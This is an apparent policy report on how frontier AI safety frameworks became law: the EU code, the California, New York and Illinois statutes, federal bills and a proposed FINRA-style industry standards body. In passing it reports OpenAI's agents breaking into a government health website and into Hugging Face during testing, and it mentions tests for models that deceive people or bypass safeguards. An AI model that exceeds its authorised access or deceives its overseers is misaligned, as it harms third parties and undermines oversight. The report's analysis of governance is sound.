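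Catastrophic risk is harder to measure than unfairness, because an auditor can count how many women an employer hired but can't observe the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Safety standards also require secrecy that fairness standards rarely need. An attacker could learn from a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a committee with members from 45 countries may be the wrong place to write one. This strengthens the case for a general public standard with separate, restricted technical tests, though outsiders would then have more trouble checking whether the tests are any good.

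### What a safety framework lacks

Even a general standard would need more than current safety frameworks provide. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's risk standards. It uses the 2025 versions, so its remarks on Anthropic describe a policy the company has since rewritten.

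| Subject | What risk standards ask for | What the frameworks usually did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of risk | A stated definition | Left it implicit |
| Finding risks | A method for identifying them | Started from a fixed list |
| Acceptable risk | Criteria tied to likelihood and severity, with reasons | Set capability thresholds, with few reasons |
| Responsibility | Accountable top management, separate oversight and enough resources | Named a person or group, but rarely mentioned resources |
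| Safeguards | A plan, evidence that they work and a judgement on the remaining risk | Listed possible safeguards, with few details on how to apply them |

The frameworks included early warning signs that trigger deeper tests, outside evaluation of models, channels for reporting serious incidents and release in stages. Ziosi and colleagues found few of these in the general standards, so a standard for frontier AI would have to borrow from both the frameworks and the general standards.

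The largest gap was in acceptable risk. American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. An AI capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, which only partly determines how much harm to expect.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first set a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it may accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity. The developer then sets pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and one for protection, such as the share of misuse attempts that safeguards block. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must reach the protection threshold, or development stops.

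Any two of these three quantities determine the third. Suppose that 20 criminal groups try a major cyberattack each year, that none could succeed without the model, and that each would have a 10 percent chance with unrestricted access. If safeguards let through a share *s* of the attempts, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.1*s*)²⁰. To keep this below 1 percent, *s* must be at most about 0.005, so the safeguards must block about 99.5 percent of attempts. For a weaker model that gives each group a 1 percent chance, blocking 95 percent is enough.

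The framework of Campos and colleagues also assigns a senior manager to own each risk and a chief risk officer to advise and challenge those managers without making risk decisions. A board committee oversees both, and auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Campos and colleagues think that, in principle, regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until that happens, they want developers to publish their own risk tolerances.

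Much of this can become a checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adapts the approach into 65 weighted criteria and applies them to twelve companies' frameworks. Campos and Gealy both work at SaferAI, and Gealy co-wrote the comparison with ISO standards and edits some of the drafts. The account of the problem and the proposed solution therefore come partly from the same small group, which has a stake in its approach being adopted.

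### One clause in standard form

In its framework, Microsoft promises to apply safeguards "so that the marginal risks a model may pose are appropriately addressed". An auditor could do little with this sentence because it doesn't specify what marginal risk is measured against, how much of it may remain, or who decides what is appropriate.

For cyberattacks, a standard could replace it with requirements like these. The figures are invented, and the first three lines follow a fictional example by Campos and colleagues.

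1. The developer shall keep the added annual probability of a cyberattack that causes $500 million or more in damage below 1 percent. The baseline is what the same attackers could do without the model.
2. The developer shall record the estimates behind this figure, including the number of likely attackers and their chances of success.
3. If a model scores 60 percent or more on the specified hacking test, its safeguards shall block at least 99.5 percent of attempts in the specified misuse test before release.
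4. People who did not build the model or its safeguards shall run both tests before release and every six months afterwards.
5. A named senior manager shall approve each release in writing, and a board committee shall review the decision within 30 days.
6. The developer shall keep the estimates, test results and approvals for ten years and show them to the auditor.

To show with 95 percent confidence that safeguards block at least 99.5 percent of attempts, testers need 598 independent attempts, all of them blocked (0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). An auditor can check the test records for this. If they show only 200 attempts, the developer has not met the third requirement, even if its managers are confident in the safeguards.

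Compliance still wouldn't guarantee safety. If 40 groups attack instead of 20, the annual risk is about 2 percent, twice the limit, even though the safeguards pass the same test. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to real-world risk remains difficult, and forecasting would have to improve before anyone could trust the first line as a legal limit.

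Some of the six requirements are closer to ready for a formal standard than others. The last three resemble what auditors already check under ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001, so SC 42 or INCITS could probably write them now. The tests in the third will need frequent changes, because a score of 60 percent no longer helps tell models apart once every new model exceeds it. These tests belong in a separate specification that a faster partner can revise. Setting the risk limit in the first requirement means deciding how much danger the public should bear, and a technical committee has no special authority to decide that.

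## Laws that adopted the companies' practice directly

Legislators can make companies' existing practices compulsory without waiting for a standards body. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later California passed a law requiring the largest developers to have one. The British security code and HACCP both took far longer to become international standards.

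### From promise to statute

The British and South Korean governments took the first public step at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to METR, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, though they agreed to seek advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Several companies missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them for it.

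California's legislature tried to go much further that summer with SB 1047. The bill would have required a written safety protocol, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the written protocol but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban.

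The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. In both states, the final law kept the part that most large developers had already accepted.

Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Australia may be next, as its government announced plans for compulsory rules on 10 November 2026. On the same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for companies: to publish frameworks, maintain security, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation,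 report incidents rapidly and adapt to new standards.

| Step | What it copied | What it added | Who judges a framework, and the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company policies (from September 2023) | The original practice | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and often a promise to halt | The company. No penalty |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to halt | A common deadline and a public list of signatories | The company. No penalty |
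| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Nearly the whole structure, including conditions for halting | Measurable risk levels, a report to the regulator on each model, outside evaluation in many cases, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office. Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, weight security and internal governance | Yearly review, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection, a ban on misleading statements about compliance | Mostly the company. Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
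| New York's RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Largely SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | Mostly the company, with the office watching. Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The approach of the California and New York laws | Annual independent audits | An independent auditor checks compliance |
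| Australia's proposal (November 2026) | Published frameworks, security and risk management | Compulsory independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, a new regulator | A new regulator, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. "Significant penalties", amount undecided |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out the promise to halt, the practice developers dispute most, but the European code includes it. Under the code, a company may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that judgment.

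### The European code and its successor

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's.

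The Act leaves the method largely open, and the code supplies one. Independent experts wrote the code, the AI Office organised the work, and hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, deals with frameworks.

More than two dozen companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

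A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will then focus on whether the company follows the code, and may consider the company's commitments when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that its own method is adequate, and it can expect more questions. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

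Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which comes only from following a harmonised standard. The AI Act lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". After that, a company could gain the presumption by following the standard, so most signatories would have good reason to switch. The code could still matter for any duty the standard left out, and the Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions to the code as standards emerge.

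The Commission is waiting to see how the code works before it requests a standard, so the code will probably be the first draft of that standard. An idea from companies' 2023 policies would then have passed through the code into a document with stronger legal effect, and the drafting would have moved to committees where company employees do much of the work.

The code requires less disclosure to the public than SB 53. Signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 requires companies to publish the full framework, with limited redactions. Outside researchers may learn more about a company's rules under SB 53, though the European regulator has more power to change those rules.

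### What the texts require of a threshold

Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR reproduces, limits what a threshold may look like. It requires companies to define "appropriate" levels of systemic risk. These must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached. The matching clause of SB 53 mainly requires the company to explain its approach, in a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" defining and assessing thresholds.

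A developer might decide that its model is dangerous only if it lets someone with no scientific training start an epidemic alone. Most biologists would call that threshold far too high, since a model could greatly help a science graduate long before reaching it. The AI Office could reject the threshold as inappropriate or ask how the company plans to measure it. California's attorney general could sue if the developer published no threshold, ignored its own or lied about following it, but would struggle to argue that the published threshold was itself illegal.

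California's SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework without official approval, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it didn't require the company to keep that promise. Anthropic also publishes a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so a company can put its more ambitious promises in a document other than its legal framework.

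The size of the penalties matters too, because a developer can gain more from a breach than it pays in fines. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.7 billion a month. If skipping a month of promised tests raised that month's revenue by 1 percent, the developer would gain about $17 million.

| Law or bill | Highest penalty in this example | Exceeds the $17 million gain? |
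| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill), one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | Yes, if detection is likely |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | Yes |

This understates how much the state laws deter companies, because a prosecutor could allege several violations and the publicity might harm a company more than the fine. Even so, the American penalties are small for companies of this size.

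### Why legislators left the thresholds open

The main argument for this design is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, defends descriptive thresholds over numerical ones because they give "important flexibility" while understanding of risk is "nascent and evolving". A legislature that wrote today's best test into a statute might be stuck with it for years. The laws already contain one number that could become outdated, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training. If a better training method produced the same abilities with a twentieth of the computing power, a model could be as dangerous as today's largest and still fall below that threshold.

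Publication also has some value on its own. Researchers can compare frameworks only because companies publish them, and an employee or journalist can check a company's conduct against its promises. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for a false statement about compliance, which wasn't clearly the case when frameworks were purely voluntary. Basel's regulators likewise accepted each bank's own model of its risks, though they also fixed common settings and checked the results.

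The argument against such laws is that they let companies judge their own safety work. Newsom made this argument when he released California's new recommendations on 18 November 2026, saying that leaving regulation to the companies meant "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". He was criticizing the federal government, but his own SB 53 has some of the same weakness.

The law can also reward vague promises. If a company promises 598 attempts to break its safeguards and makes only 200, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that 200 attempts were too few. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a better, more specific framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove the numbers. Competition and public criticism push companies to keep them, and it's too early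 to tell whether that pressure outweighs the legal risk.

Compliance audits such as those in Illinois can catch a company that made 200 attempts instead of the 598 it promised, but they can't do much about a company that never promised a number. The auditor may also want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

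California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows another way to hold a company to a standard it didn't set. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These claims rest on older, general laws, and a court applying them can ask whether OpenAI endangered people, regardless of what its framework promised. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified.

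A legislature could keep the flexibility and still take the final decision away from the company by giving a regulator the power to set minimum thresholds and revise them without a new statute. In the United States, this became part of a larger dispute over whether the states should write these laws at all.

### How settled the duty is

The duty to have a framework is arguably close to settled. The EU and three American states have adopted some form of it, and Australia's government wants to. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans support federal bills that would require a risk framework. Meta's refusal to sign the European code is weak evidence against a settled duty, because Meta already had a framework with thresholds and was objecting to that particular set of rules.

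In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The Republican administration therefore opposed a duty that a very conservative Utah committee had accepted.

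The administration's objection seems to be mainly about authority. It has been trying to stop states from regulating AI development in general, and by December it had set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer. Since the administration wants auditors in the companies, it is unlikely to think written safety rules are pointless, but it prefers arrangements that it controls and that no court can enforce.

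The frameworks' contents are much less settled. The companies define even their common thresholds differently, and of the laws now in force, only the European one gives an official real power to object. Australia hasn't decided what a "serious risk" is, which companies the rules would cover or what counts as an incident. It also hasn't decided how far to protect companies that report their own failures. Without protection, they could again do worse than companies that hide theirs. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on using such reports against the company in enforcement. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement left this out, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protection.

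Legislators also disagree about which companies are large enough to need a framework. The requirement in SB 53 starts at $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI development but had $60 million in revenue would be exempt, however capable its model.

### Federal override

Congress can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. A federal law can be a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which stops them only from demanding less. If federal law gave a company five days to report an incident, a state's two-day limit would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling. A ten-day limit would not remain in force under either.

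The technology industry has mostly wanted a federal ceiling that state laws cannot exceed. Its trade group CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes this estimate as resting on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His point is fair for AI law in general but has little force for the framework laws, which apply only to very large developers and closely resemble one another.

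Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have had little success so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. His administration followed with a plan for Congress in March 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the plan as favouring "industry-led standards" and opposing a new federal rulemaking body for AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force.

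In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and admit auditors every six months. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the draft as raising "leading state-level" laws to national standards, so Congress would have adopted rules that states had taken from the companies' own practice.

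The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require a published framework and a yearly audit from any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those thresholds would cover the start-up that SB 53 misses. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

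The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, which goes well beyond checking compliance. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion), so on a simple comparison the model passes, even though an aircraft regulator would never accept a 1 percent chance of disaster. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, relying mainly on information from the developer. A public standard for acceptable risk is better than none, but this one could permit a great deal of risk.

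The July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it had in mind. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would instead set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported the next day that the revised bill also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

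Two rival proposals followed within two weeks. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would give a Commerce Department regulator power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who sets the safety bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release |
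| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would most reduce the companies' control over thresholds, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three is close to becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January, but the president, who has resisted binding rules, can still veto legislation.

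A federal floor would also need someone to decide which state laws are stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this as an open question about Trahan's outline. It's easy to answer for reporting deadlines, but harder if one law requires a strict audit every year and the other requires a lighter one every six months. A developer could refuse to follow the state's version and argue in court that the federal one protected people better.

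Expert recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November would have California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. According to CalMatters, the recommendations also include cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, licensing auditors, and considering having officials assign auditors to companies. The outside audits and the shutdown capability resemble parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

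Newsom wants the legislature, which returns on 7 December, to pass the package before he leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on it from January if the legislature hasn't passed it by then. Much of the package falls in the three areas that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating. The November version would let California keep any rule more protective than the federal one.

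## A standards authority run by the industry

While Congress and the states argue over who should regulate frontier AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the industry funds and partly governs it, and that it sets and enforces rules for its members. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, the AI companies' body would have no government supervisor.

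### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that resigns or is expelled has to leave the business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for most of its work.

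FINRA usually can't put a new rule into effect by itself. It sends the proposal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules. FINRA's rules pass the test of public authorship because a public agency makes the final decision, even though the industry pays for the rule-making.

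FINRA's examiners inspect each firm at least once every few years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony, and refusing to provide them breaks FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise unsupervised.

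Even with these powers, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to meet their obligations. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes and so has some interest in finding fault.

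### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested creating an AI equivalent of FINRA on 14 July 2026. The month before, the Trump administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). With a standing body and published procedures, developers would at least know what to expect.

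In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body that would class a model as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks. The body would encourage the developers of such models to publish technical details, vet key staff, keep their systems secure and pay for safety research. Each company would also share new frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would design them with the companies at first, and later write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

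Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could release it in the United States. The requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country, but less capable models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum and no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would have complied. The review also depends on a release, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a model that a company uses only internally. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers.

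Many executives welcomed the plan. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". According to Kahn, even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preferred agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, because it would be part of the government and could block model releases from its first day.

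The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. The American electricity industry shows why a plan matters. It founded a reliability council in 1968, but its standards remained voluntary until Congress made compliance compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. Hassabis thinks that formal rules "could quickly follow" successful tests, but they would probably need an act of Congress too.

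### From a federal plan to a private one

For a while the government seemed likely to supervise the new body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. Under the proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, the SEC would have overseen the regulator. Congress gave the SEC its power over self-regulatory bodies in order to police the securities industry, so it's unclear whether an executive order could have extended that power to AI developers.

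A draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it. In September OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would work with others on voluntary standards "with or without government support", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

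OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Unnamed people told The Information the body's name and launch date, and said it would have no government oversight. A news aggregator has since reported that the body has launched, but neither the companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so the authority is best treated as a plan.

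In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary organisation, to advance safety research and evaluations and to support industry best practice (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the new authority would go further by setting standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

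| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Voluntary at first, with a compulsory test for American release later | No legal duty to join |
| Money | Mostly member fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Final say over rules | The SEC | The body, under federal oversight of an unspecified kind | No government approval |
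| How it checks firms | Regular examinations, with power to demand records | Tests on models that companies share before release | Standards for tests, incident reports and outside auditors |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first, then no American release for models that fail | Not announced |

FINRA's strongest sanction works only because membership is compulsory. A member of a voluntary body can resign instead of paying a penalty, so it never has to lose more than it would by leaving. In the payoff table for costly safety practices, a firm gained 1 by not adopting the practice. Suppose the body fines that firm 3, but the firm would lose only 0.5 in reputation by resigning. It can skip the practice, resign and still come out ahead by 0.5, however large the fine.

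Developers would have more to lose by leaving if big customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on membership. Buyers insisted on OHSAS 18001, the private workplace safety standard that spread while ISO had none, because they wanted to protect their own brands from their suppliers' accidents. But a company that buys an AI model to write software has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

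### The public supervision that exists

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber abilities. If a model meets a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected "trusted partners". Developers take part voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

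The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities during training and use, empower an internal team to verify their controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. According to the newsletter AI Central, the text is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and sets no deadlines or penalties. The newsletter also argues that every signatory already had similar controls. If so, the Accord changed little inside those companies, though it could still make the controls harder to drop.

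As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor what the companies did under the Accord, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

The obvious body to do this is a small centre within NIST, the federal standards agency. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At $500,000 a person, that would pay for 20 researchers, with nothing left for computing power.

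CAISSI has had no permanent head since July. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

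CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders have lost a source of government test results to compare with the companies' claims. Some of CAISSI's other work has continued, since NIST and its partner agencies issued voluntary practices for handling AI incidents in October, according to ExecutiveGov.

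The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more power over the companies than CAISSI does. It is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. It can compel companies to hand over documents and can act against deceptive claims, but it has no safety standard for AI models to enforce. No public body therefore approves the industry's rules in advance and hears appeals afterwards, as the SEC does for FINRA.

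### Private certifiers with a public licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each of which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, but it would protect developers from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have wrongfully harmed) when the harm came from a customer's misuse of their model.

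Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $2 billion to victims of such misuse. Its expected cost is $20 million a year (0.01 × $2 billion). If certification removed that risk and required $15 million a year of extra safety work, the developer would gain $5 million a year by opting in, so it would have a reason to do so even without a penalty for staying out.

Somebody else has to bear the loss, though. Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be impossible to find or have no money. The arrangement benefits the public only if the extra safety work prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

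Ball wants certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and he takes no position on which approach is best. He argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. But competition could also reward the least demanding certifier. If one requires $15 million of safety work and another offers the same legal protection for $2 million, developers will prefer the cheaper one, just as British firms preferred ordinary certification to c:cure. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would probably depend on a government able to recognise weak certifiers and willing to act against them.

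Ball's plan goes further than Hassabis's in that it would regulate the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. Ball favors this partly because developers now change their models almost weekly. A body that reviews each model before release has to decide which changes count as a new model.

California has enacted part of this idea. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems for safety, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The announcement describes no protection from lawsuits, which Ball relied on to attract developers. Without some reward, companies have less reason to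 volunteer. The expert recommendations that Newsom released in November would avoid this problem by making independent testing compulsory.

### Five problems for an industry body

Nine days after Hassabis's essay, the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. It sets out five problems that a FINRA-style body would have to solve. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

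The first concern about a standards authority run by the industry is whether it would be independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid this conflict of interest by having its public governors outnumber the industry's representatives. Even that may not be enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent, although his essay says only that it should include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

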